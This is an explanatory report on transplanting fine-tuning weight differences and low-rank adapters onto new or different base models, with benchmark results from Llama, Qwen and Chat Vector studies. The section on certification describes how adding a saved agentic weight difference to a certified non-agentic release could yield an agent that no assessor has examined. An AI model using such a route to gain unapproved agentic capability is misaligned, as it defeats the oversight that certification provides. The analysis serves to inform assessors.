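# Transplanting agentic fine-tuning onto new and different base models

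## What a fine-tuning weight difference is and what a new base model changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers stored mostly in rectangular matrices, and training adjusts them. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that starts from already trained weights. Anyone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract the first set from the second and save the difference. In the last few years, researchers have tried adding this difference to other models, hoping to give them the new skill without repeating the training.

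### Base models, post-training and agents

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes two main stages in making a language model. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word over a vast collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Any training after that is called post-training.

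*WildTrace* (2026) lists three methods that post-training typically combines. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate well-written example answers. In preference training, it learns from a better and a worse answer to the same question, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a score determines how its weights change. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several answers to one prompt, compares each answer's score with those of the rest of the group, and makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

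An AI agent is a model plus a harness, the software that formats the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which calls this software "scaffolding", describes agents as systems that pursue goals with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. Agentic fine-tuning is post-training that teaches a model to pursue a task over many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. According to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), early work mostly used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies demonstrations of search queries, code runs and calls to other programs. Later work added reinforcement learning, so that the model learns by trial and error when to use a tool and which one. As *SENTINEL* (2026) explains, the reward can come at the end for the whole task or along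 the way for single steps.

Some of an agent's ability is already present in the base model before post-training. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six open base models on agent benchmarks without changing their weights. They rewrote the harness so that each task looked like a document to continue, supplied the first few steps from an instruction-tuned model's attempt, and gave a one-time hint when the model repeated itself or tried to submit before editing anything. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 34% on a single attempt with one harness and 39% with another. Gemma4-26B-A4B fixed 7% and 5%. The borrowed opening steps probably inflate these figures somewhat, although the researchers checked that none of them gave away the solution.

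Some of this ability seems to come from what developers now put into pretraining. Qin and colleagues also followed a 30-billion-parameter model of their own through pretraining, and its score rose from 10% to 27% during the first stage that included records resembling agents at work. That stage also lengthened the text the model could handle from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only what post-training changed, so a transplant does not carry over any agentic skill the base model already had.

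### The weight difference

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed treating the change from fine-tuning as an object that one can add, subtract and combine. They called it a task vector; later papers also say chat vector, diff vector or parameter delta. Here it is the weight difference. If θ stands for all the weights of a model in a fixed order, then

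τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

and applying it to some other model gives

θ_new = θ_recipient + λτ

The pair of models on the right of the first formula is the donor, and the model that gets the addition is the recipient. A transplant is any addition whose recipient is not the base model that the fine-tuning started from. The number λ is the scaling coefficient. The second formula returns the fine-tuned model when λ = 1 and the recipient is the donor's own base. For any other recipient, the right λ has to be found by experiment, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing on held-out data.

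A single two-by-two matrix is enough to follow the arithmetic. The numbers below are invented.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Donor, base | 1.0, 0.5 | −0.2, 0.8 |
| Donor, fine-tuned | 1.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Weight difference τ | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.4, −0.2 |
| Recipient | 1.1, 0.3 | −0.1, 0.9 |
| Recipient + τ | 1.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Recipient + 0.5τ | 1.2, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8 |

A real model has hundreds of such matrices, many with thousands of rows, but the operation is the same for each entry and requires no training data or gradients.

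Ilharco and colleagues showed in several experiments that adding or subtracting a weight difference can have the intended effect, even though a neural network is far from linear. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting difference from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely declined. Changing the weights by a random amount of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the direction of the change, not just its size. In another experiment, they added the differences from two image-classification tasks to one model, which kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two models fine-tuned separately on each task.

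All of these experiments used models that came from the same pretrained weights, and the paper lists this as a limitation, along with the need for identical architectures. Task arithmetic therefore supplied the idea and the notation but did not test a transplant onto a new base model. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested one a year later, using a base model that had been further pretrained in Chinese.

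### Low-rank adapters and singular values

A full weight difference is as large as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had a more economical way of storing a change, which most people who fine-tune on a small budget now use. They freeze the original matrix W and train two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with W + BA instead of W. The change is then

ΔW = BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Together, B and A form a low-rank adapter, or LoRA.

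A rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) numbers, while the full matrix has d × k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical value for both d and k, and 8 for r. At those sizes, the adapter has 65,536 numbers and the full matrix has 16.8 million, or 256 times as many. The savings over a whole model can be larger, because not every matrix needs an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

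Training starts with B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. After training, one can compute BA, scale it by the constant multiplier used in practice, and add the result to W. Subtracting that result later restores W. An adapter is therefore a compressed weight difference, and everything above about donors and recipients applies to it.

The τ in the worked example happens to have rank 1. Its second row is twice its first, so it equals the column (1, 2) times the row (0.2, −0.1). Factoring a matrix this small saves no storage, since both forms take four numbers.

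Most matrices do not factor so neatly, and singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for seeing how close they come. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction it responds to, an output direction it produces, and a strength, called the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The example τ has a single piece of strength 0.5, which responds to inputs along (2, −1) and produces outputs along (1, 2). A full weight difference from a real model may have thousands of pieces per matrix. Keeping the strongest r of them gives the closest rank-r matrix, which reduces a full weight difference to something the size of an adapter. This matrix is closest in its numerical values, but the weak directions it drops can still matter for what the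 model does.

### Three kinds of recipient

Subtraction seldom causes trouble, because the donor's two models normally have the same architecture. Addition is more demanding, because every matrix in τ needs a counterpart of the same height and width in the recipient, and it must be clear which matrices correspond. The donor and recipient must have the same number of layers and the same matrix shapes within each layer. They must also share a vocabulary, the numbered list of tokens a model works with, because the network's first and last matrices have an entry for every token.

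The most favourable recipient is the donor's own base model after further training. The two then share a lineage, meaning descent from the same pretrained weights, and their shapes match unless someone has changed them. For example, Huang and colleagues worked with Breeze, a version of Mistral-7B with additional pretraining in Traditional Chinese and a different vocabulary size, so they left out the first and last matrices of the weight difference and added the rest.

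Matching shapes do not guarantee a good result even here. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained personal adapters for tagging films on Qwen3-4B and copied them unchanged onto Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release with the same architecture and further training. The adapters loaded without errors, but accuracy was 7.2 percentage points lower than on the old model. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to each layer receiving different inputs from the ones the adapter learned on. In the toy example, changing the input from (1, 1) to (1, 2) reduces τ's contribution to the output from (0.1, 0.2) to zero, because (1, 2) is at right angles to the only direction τ responds to.

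A new version with the same architecture is a less certain case. Lin and colleagues' main example is the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open models Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, where every matrix in the old difference can be added to its counterpart in the new model. They hypothesize that the same fine-tuning would have moved both versions' weights by roughly the same amount in the same direction, so the old difference can stand in for the new one. Matching shapes alone are no reason to believe this. If a developer trains the new version from a fresh random start, its matrices can have the same dimensions while row 17 has an unrelated function, and adding the old difference would combine unrelated numbers. Lin and colleagues found that transplants worked best between versions with linear mode connectivity, which means that every model on the straight line between the two sets of weights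 has a low loss.

Plain addition usually fails when the recipient is from a different family or of a different size. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) points out that the weights of such models may have no direct correspondence. Similar product names don't guarantee one either. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers where Qwen3-1.7B has 28, and three out of every four of its layers use a different attention mechanism that lacks the matrices an old adapter would attach to. The feed-forward matrices have the same shape in both models, but because the layer counts differ, there is no given rule for pairing them. Phi-4-mini matches Phi-3.5-mini more closely, with the same number of layers and the same width, but its vocabulary is six times as large and its attention heads are arranged differently, so only some of the old matrices have a counterpart.

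The table uses the model configurations that Chen and colleagues report.

| Donor's base → recipient | Layers | Vocabulary | Can one add τ directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36 → 36 | 151,936 → 151,936 | Yes, everywhere |
| Phi-3.5-mini → Phi-4-mini | 32 → 32 | 32,064 → 200,064 | Only for some matrices |
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3.5-2B | 28 → 24 | 151,936 → 248,320 | No |

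Where addition fails or gives poor results, the alternative to starting over is to first convert the difference to suit the recipient model. For adapters, this conversion is called porting. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) proposes one conversion method and says that earlier methods still fall significantly short of direct fine-tuning.

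### The question for certification

Developers want transplants because they save money. Lin and colleagues start from the problem that developers must repeat expensive post-training for every new pretrained version. The same saving creates a problem for anyone who wants to approve models one version at a time.

Suppose that, under a hypothetical certification scheme, an assessor concludes that a model answers questions and drafts text but does not pursue tasks on its own, and approves it as a non-agentic tool. Suppose also that the developer publishes the weights of this certified release, because τ can't be added to a model that is available only through a web service. Someone else already has an agentic weight difference, perhaps from turning an earlier version into an agent. Can that person add it to this certified release and each later one, and get a working agent every time without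 more training?

If so, the assessor has approved θ_recipient, but people run θ_recipient + λτ, which no assessor has examined. One expensive training run would then serve a whole series of releases, and the weight difference might fit in a file of a few tens of megabytes. But a certified release would probably be a finished assistant with its own post-training, so the agentic difference would be added to other changes it was never trained alongside. If base models can already fix a third of the bugs in a benchmark under a suitable harness, an approved "tool" may also need less added to it than one would expect from its certificate, which is a problem for the assessor whether or not transplants work.

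A saved weight difference is harder to apply to later releases of the base model. More training changes the inputs that each layer receives, and after a redesign as large as Qwen3.5's, the difference can't simply be added to the new weights. Someone has to convert it or train a new one.

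## Adding a saved weight difference to a new version of the same model

A transplant is simplest when the new version of a model keeps the old architecture. Researchers have studied this case most closely with Meta's Llama models, because Meta published both the base and instruction-tuned weights of several versions.

### The procedure

The first step is to obtain three checkpoints (saved sets of weights): the donor before fine-tuning, the donor after fine-tuning, and the recipient. The "before" checkpoint has to be the one that the fine-tuning actually started from, which is easy to get wrong. For example, DeepSeek's two reasoning models built on Llama started from different kinds of checkpoint. According to *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the 8-billion-parameter model started from the Llama 3.1 base model and the 70-billion-parameter model from Llama 3.3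 Instruct. Subtracting a base model from the larger one would give a difference that includes Meta's post-training as well as DeepSeek's.

Sometimes the starting checkpoint isn't public. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) lists several models released only as chat versions, including Phi-4, whose base model Microsoft withheld for safety reasons. Outsiders can't compute how post-training changed such a model's weights, but they can fine-tune the chat version further and save the resulting weight difference.

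The next steps are to subtract the weights matrix by matrix and then choose the scaling coefficient λ. The usual first try is λ = 1. Cao and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 1.5 when they added Llama 3's weight difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. Most scores changed little over that range, and the best were usually near 1. It is easy to try several values, since each requires only an addition and a round of testing.

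Adding the difference is simple unless the recipient has a different vocabulary, which changes the number of rows in its embedding and output matrices, the first and last in the network. Developers who adapt a model to a new language often enlarge both matrices, because a vocabulary built mostly from English breaks text in other scripts into many small pieces. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 needs about three and a half times as many steps to process Amharic text with its original vocabulary as with an enlarged one. By default, they add 10,000 tokens, start each one with the average of the rows for the old tokens that spelled it, and then adjust these values through further pretraining.

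The saved weight difference has no rows for the new tokens. One option is to leave out both matrices, as Huang and colleagues did with Breeze. Another is to add the difference only to the rows of tokens that both models have.

Leaving out the embeddings can damage the chat format. Chat models rely on special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and a base model may never have been trained to use them. If the transplant skips their embedding rows, the new model may not treat a user's question as something to answer. Copying those rows from the donor's chat model fixes this. Yamaguchi and colleagues do so in ElChat, a related method that trains a chat model directly on text in a new language and then blends it with the original. Without this step, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 58% to 37% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 47% to 39% on IFEval,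 which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. Although ElChat is not a transplant, a transplanted model depends on the same tokens. The harness also has to format its prompts with the template used to train the donor.

The last step is to test the new model, because adding the difference doesn't show whether it suits the recipient. Comparing the result only with the untuned recipient can be misleading. In the results that Cao and colleagues report, the Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters scores 1.3% on GSM8K, while the 8-billion version scores 50%. The larger model is surely not worse at arithmetic, and it probably failed to give its answers in the form that the scoring program expected. A transplant raised its score to 92.3%, but much of that gain may be formatting. Better comparisons are the donor's fine-tuned model and the official fine-tuned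 version of the recipient, if there is one.

### Chat Vector: a new language without new chat training

Huang and colleagues appear to have been the first to do this with modern chat models. Lin and colleagues cite a precedent among older text classifiers, in which Yujia Qin and others reused fine-tuning updates on successive versions of the RoBERTa model in 2023.

Huang and colleagues wanted to overcome a shortage of data. Meta had turned Llama 2 into a chat model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward. The chat model worked mainly in English, and repeating the process in another language would have meant collecting human judgements in that language. Huang and colleagues instead continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They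 then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat and base models.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Chinese base model on about 80,000 questions and answers, most of them written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then graded the models out of 10 on 80 translated questions. The transplant scored 7.03, the fine-tuned model 6.13, and a model with both 7.37. On Chinese-LLaMA, which another team had adapted to Chinese, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than the transplant, 7.58 to 7.07, but the combination was again best at 7.86. In Korean, the transplant scored 6.08 and a fine-tuned model 4.15. Breeze scored 7.77 with Mistral's instruction-tuning difference added at λ = 0.5, while Breeze's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.34.

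The transplant carried over some behavior that was absent from the Chinese fine-tuning data. On prompts designed to elicit insults, the fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model gave unsafe answers 66% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the transplanted model. In a separate test of 7-billion-parameter models on English questions, the fine-tuned model scored 1.64 and the transplanted model scored 7.04.

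The main failure was that some models replied in English. On a set of Chinese safety prompts, Chinese-LLaMA with the full weight difference answered in Chinese only 20.9% of the time. Halving the difference raised this to 99.9%, but the model then followed instructions much less well. Its grade fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and its rate of unsafe answers to the insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When Chinese-LLaMA first received ordinary fine-tuning in Chinese, half the difference preserved both the language and the quality. So although Cao and colleagues found that changing λ made little difference with Llama 3.1, this isn't true in general. Here the donor had been trained to answer in English, and lowering λ weakens that habit along with everything else the donor learned in fine-tuning.

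All the grading was automatic. Huang and colleagues also couldn't compare the transplant with real reinforcement learning in Chinese, because they had no access to Meta's feedback data. Later results have been more mixed. Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Telugu, enlarging the vocabulary for each. On maths problems in Bengali, the Qwen transplant got 60% right, compared with 23% for the original chat model, while the Llama transplant got 31%, compared with 30%. On two multiple-choice tests in the new languages, the Llama transplant scored below both the original base model and the original chat model. Yamaguchi and colleagues had retrained only the vocabulary matrices and the first two and last two layers, so a recipient can give poor results even when its middle layers are identical to the donor's.

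### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Adapting a base model to Chinese changes it in one direction, for one purpose. A new release of a general model is a broader change, and it is closer to what a developer faces every few months. Cao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied this case in a paper presented at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Their formula is the same as Chat Vector's with λ = 1, and they tested it in four situations:

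1. adding a general instruction-tuning difference to a new base model;
2. adding a specialised difference, in this case from a medical model;
3. adding a difference to a base model after further pretraining on new material;
4. adding a general and a specialised difference together, each with its own coefficient.

In the first test, they subtracted the weights of the Llama 3 base model from those of Llama 3 Instruct and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The table gives percentage scores for the old Instruct model, the transplant and Meta's official Llama 3.1 Instruct. The last column, calculated from those scores, shows the transplant's score as a share of the official model's at 70B.

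| Test | 8B: old Instruct | 8B: transplant | 8B: official | 70B: old Instruct | 70B: transplant | 70B: official | 70B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 98% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 94% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 | 96% |
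| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.2 | 64.6 | 69.5 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 98% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 70.6 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 95% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 81.4 | 78.5 | 84.2 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 97% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 27.6 | 28.9 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 82.1 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 100% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8 | 30.6 | 29.7 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 90% |
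| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 60.9 | 60.3 | 68.8 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 97% |

At 8B, the model with the added weight difference follows instructions about as well as the official model, scoring 72.3 on IFEval against 71.5. It does far worse on MATH, scoring 28.9 against 49.7.

Cao and colleagues' main claim is that the 70B transplant reaches about 95% of the official model's performance on average. The arithmetic is correct. Over all twelve tests, including two on tool calling that the table omits, the transplant averages 75.9 and the official model 80.1, which is 94.8%. On MATH, however, the figure is only 75%. The donor, the old Llama 3 Instruct, averages 76.2 without any transplant, or 95.2% of the official score, and it beats the 70B transplant on seven of the twelve tests. At that size, the experiment shows that the weight difference still works on the new base model, but a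 user would have done about as well by keeping the old Instruct model. At 8B, the transplant averages slightly more than its donor, 59.9 against 58.9, but only about 90% of the official model's average.

Cao and colleagues attribute the improvements over the old Instruct models to the newer base model. This is plausible, but the IFEval results don't fit this explanation well. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored lower on IFEval than the Llama 3 base model (32.3 against 40.0), yet the transplant beat Llama 3 Instruct by six points.

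They also report a "transfer efficiency" of 98%, which is easy to misread. They predict a transplant's score from three others:

predicted score = recipient's base + donor's fine-tuned − donor's base

For MATH at 8B, the formula gives 11.3 + 27.6 − 10.4 = 28.5, close to the actual 28.9. Over more than 500 measurements at each model size, the predictions explain over 99% of the variation in the actual scores, with a fitted slope of 0.98. Part of that fit comes from combining tests with scores near zero and tests with scores near 100. Individual predictions can be well off. For IFEval at 8B, the formula gives 58.5, but the transplant scored 72.3. The 98% efficiency means that the donor's improvement reappeared in the recipient. The formula doesn't include the official Llama 3.1 Instruct's scores, so a transplant with that efficiency can still be 21 points behind the official model on MATH.

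In the medical test, the donor was Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a community model that averages 93.0 on six medical exams, compared with 77.5 for Llama 3 Instruct. Adding its weight difference to Llama 3.1 gave an average of 89.8, so about four-fifths of the advantage remained. When Cao and colleagues instead added half of the medical difference and half of Llama 3.1's own instruction-tuning difference, the medical average dropped to 84.1, while the MATH score rose from 24.4 to 40.8.

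To test continued pretraining, they briefly trained the Llama 3.1 base models on a single short document about an invented scientist, Dr. Fantasy, and then added Llama 3.1's own instruction-tuning difference. The resulting models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document correctly, while the official Instruct models got none right. Most general scores stayed within a few points of the official ones, but at 8B the HumanEval score fell from 69.5 to 60.4. This drop occurred even though this is a very easy test of continued pretraining, since a few dozen to a hundred or so training steps on one document should hardly change a model.

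### Old post-training on a new base model

The MATH result has two possible explanations. Skill at hard mathematics might be unusually fragile and get lost in the transplant, or the old weight difference might never have contained it, because Meta improved its mathematics training between the two versions. Lin and colleagues ran the transplant in both directions at 8B, which helps distinguish between these explanations. They call moving an old difference to a new base model "recycling" and moving a new difference to an old base model "backporting".

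| Model (8B) | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU | GPQA | ARC Challenge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 17.3 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 22.3 | 79.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 28.8 | 81.1 | 64.9 | 31.5 | 82.4 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 base + new difference | 44.7 | 82.8 | 70.0 | 25.9 | 83.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 19.3 | 56.6 | 66.8 | 21.9 | 79.2 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 50.3 | 86.5 | 72.9 | 31.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
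| Llama 3.1 base + old difference | 29.9 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 32.6 | 82.9 | 83.3 |

The two base models score almost the same on MATH. The old version's weight difference adds 11.5 points to its own base model and 10.6 to the new one. The new version's weight difference adds 31 points to its own base model and 27.4 to the old one. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on which post-training produced the difference, and most of the gain transfers to the other base model. MMLU results follow the same pattern.

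GPQA is an exception. Adding the new difference to the old base model raises its score to only 25.9, well below the 31.5 of Llama 3.0 Instruct. Lin and colleagues emphasise the opposite direction, where adding the old difference to the new base model improves its GPQA score by 10.7 points and takes it past the official Llama 3.1 Instruct. But GPQA questions have four options, and both base models score below the 25% expected from random guessing, so some of the 10.7 points probably come from answering in the required form. The resulting model scores only 1.1 points above Llama 3.0 Instruct.

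The MATH result suggests that a transplant gives the new base model the donor's old post-training, but not the improvements the developer has since made to post-training. An agent made by adding last year's agentic weight difference to this year's base model would probably perform roughly like last year's agent, perhaps with some benefit from the better base. Cao and colleagues' half-and-half mixture recovers part of the newer training, but it requires the new release's own weight difference and weakens the specialised skill.

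The similarity between Llama 3 and 3.1 may also make this pair an easy case. Cao and colleagues compared the directions of several weight differences. Those of Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct were notably similar, which they attribute to shared training data. The difference for DeepSeek's 8B reasoning model was almost at right angles to that of Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though both models share a base. Lin and colleagues also moved fine-tuning between checkpoints from a single pretraining run, and some of those transplants made the receiving checkpoint worse.

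### Recipients that are already assistants

The transplants between Llama versions described above all went into a plain base model, but a certified release would more likely be a finished assistant. Lin and colleagues also tested transplants into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct separately on roughly 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, subtracted the original Instruct weights, and added each difference to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The scores are from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in many languages.

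| Model (8B) | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + old difference | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Llama 3.1 Instruct started out worse at Turkish than its predecessor, and the transplant's gain of 15.5 points only brought it level with the old fine-tuned model. In Malagasy, the transplant exceeded the old model by 1.5 points. In Sinhala, the new release was already better than the old fine-tuned model, and the transplant lowered its score slightly. An old weight difference is only worth adding while it contains something the new release lacks. The test was multiple-choice, so it did not measure whether Llama 3.1 Instruct kept its conversational abilities.

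Two more recent methods train a base model in order to update its Instruct version. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning an Instruct model directly often brings little improvement and sometimes makes it worse. Because the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version differ by less than 2% on average, the method fine-tunes the base model and adds the resulting weight change to the Instruct model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the same formula to transfer what a base model learned from synthetic documents to its Instruct version.

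Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, keep this arrangement but change the training. Before training starts, the Instruct model reads each example answer, and they record the probability q that it gives to every correct next token. They then train a low-rank adapter on the base model, multiplying each token's loss by its q:

loss = sum over tokens of q × (−log p)

Here p is the probability that the base model with its adapter assigns to the same token. Tokens with low probability under the Instruct model have little influence, which should make the adapter fit better when added to that model.

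Ruan and colleagues compared the methods by training on 2,000 maths problems and averaging accuracy over five competition-style tests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct initially scored 16.8%. Direct fine-tuning cut this to 8.9%, while Shadow-FT raised it to 18.0% and GIFT raised it to 22.0%. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct started at 41.3%. Shadow-FT reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, while GIFT improved it slightly to 42.9%. When GIFT used the base model's probabilities instead of the Instruct model's, Qwen scored 41.0%, so the guidance from the recipient seems to matter. Ruan and colleagues were testing a method that competes with their own, but the results suggest that plain addition can harm a recipient whose post-training is already strong. GIFT requires access to the recipient before training begins, which someone reusing an old weight difference on a later release doesn't have.

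## Why a transplant works on one recipient and fails on another

Shadow-FT adds a weight difference to every recipient in the same way, but this raised the maths scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and lowered those of Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. The outcome depends on how the recipient's loss changes as its weights move in the direction of the added difference.

### Slope and curvature at the recipient

Let θ' stand for the recipient's weights and L for its average loss on examples of the task, where lower is better. For a small change, calculus gives the approximation

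L(θ' + λτ) ≈ L(θ') + λ g'·τ + (λ²/2) τᵀH'τ

As before, τ is the weight difference and λ the scaling coefficient. The gradient g' has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss rises when that weight increases. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of τ and adding the results gives g'·τ, the slope of the loss along τ. The Hessian H' is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slopes change, and τᵀH'τ is the curvature along τ.

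In an invented example with two weights, τ = (0.2, 0.1) is added at λ = 1. If the recipient's gradient is (−1, −0.5), then g'·τ = −0.2 − 0.05 = −0.25, and the loss falls by about 0.25. If only the sign of the first slope changes, making the gradient (1, −0.5), then g'·τ = 0.2 − 0.05 = +0.15, and the same addition raises the loss by about 0.15.

Curvature can make a transplant fail even when the slope is favourable. If the recipient with gradient (−1, −0.5) has a curvature of 0.5 along τ, the full difference changes the loss by −0.25 + 0.25 = 0, while half of it gives −0.125 + 0.0625 = −0.0625. With positive curvature, the best coefficient is −g'·τ / τᵀH'τ, which is 0.5 here. Lowering λ can therefore fix a transplant that overshoots, but not one with an unfavourable slope, where the loss rises from the first small step.

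Overshooting can happen even when the weight difference goes back into the model it came from. *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four kinds of puzzle, one kind at a time, and kept a fraction λ of the weight change after each stretch of training. In supervised fine-tuning with stretches of 32 batches, keeping 40% of each change gave an average gain of 41.5 points across the four puzzles, compared with 30.4 points for keeping all of it. The full change overshot for the four-puzzle average, though not necessarily for the puzzle being trained.

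The approximation is weak for large differences because g' and H' describe the loss only near θ'. Its largest omitted term is cubic, so doubling τ multiplies that term by eight. Real differences vary widely in size. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found an average relative change of 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3, 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.6% for Llama 3.2 1B. A transplant also changes every layer at once, and each changed layer alters the inputs of the next.

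### A weight difference as a sum of gradients

Training moves weights downhill on the donor's loss, so τ should point in a direction that was downhill for the donor. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove an exact version of this. After one step of plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with learning rate η,

τ = −ηg

where g is the gradient at the donor's base model. Putting this into the slope term gives λ g'·τ = −λη g'·g. A small enough transplant therefore helps when the donor's and recipient's gradients on the task are less than 90 degrees apart. In the invented example, a donor gradient of (−2, −1) and η = 0.1 produce τ = (0.2, 0.1). The recipient that improves has a gradient in exactly the donor's direction, and the one that gets worse has a gradient 127 degrees away.

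Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and each step changes the gradient for the next. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting error is proportional to η² and depends on the curvature. On seven image benchmarks, the gradients of the first five passes through the data had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient of the first pass (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Their proof doesn't strictly cover Adam, the family of training algorithms that Lin and colleagues and many others use for language models. It also concerns differences added back to the base they came from, so whether a new base model has a similar gradient has to be measured.

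Son and colleagues describe weight differences as built from two ingredients, the inputs a layer receives and the gradients at its output. For a single matrix and a single training example, the update is −η δxᵀ, where x is the input and δ the gradient at the output. If the recipient has input x' and output gradient δ' on the same example, the slope term becomes

−λη (δ·δ')(x·x')

The transplant has its full first-order effect only if the recipient represents the example much as the donor did, on both the input and output sides of the matrix. Chen and colleagues blamed changed layer inputs for their film-tagging adapters' loss of accuracy, and the factor x·x' measures that change.

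### Loss along the line between two models

Researchers who want to know about larger distances measure the loss directly at points along a line. For models A and B of the same shape, they compute

θ(s) = (1 − s)θ_A + sθ_B

for values of s from 0 to 1 and test each blended model on the same data. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a study of small networks, uses 51 evenly spaced points. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models have linear mode connectivity. If it rises in between, the height of the rise is the loss barrier.

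The barrier is commonly calculated in two ways. The one that *BUMP* (2026) attributes to Jonathan Frankle and others takes the highest loss on the line and subtracts the average of the two end losses, which assumes that the ends are about equally good. The other, used in the study of small networks, takes the loss at each point and subtracts the value at that point on a straight line between the two end losses. Suppose model A has a loss of 1, model B has a loss of 2, and the loss rises evenly between them. The first method gives a barrier of 0.5 and the second gives zero. The choice matters for transplants because an old base model and its improved successor are seldom equally good.

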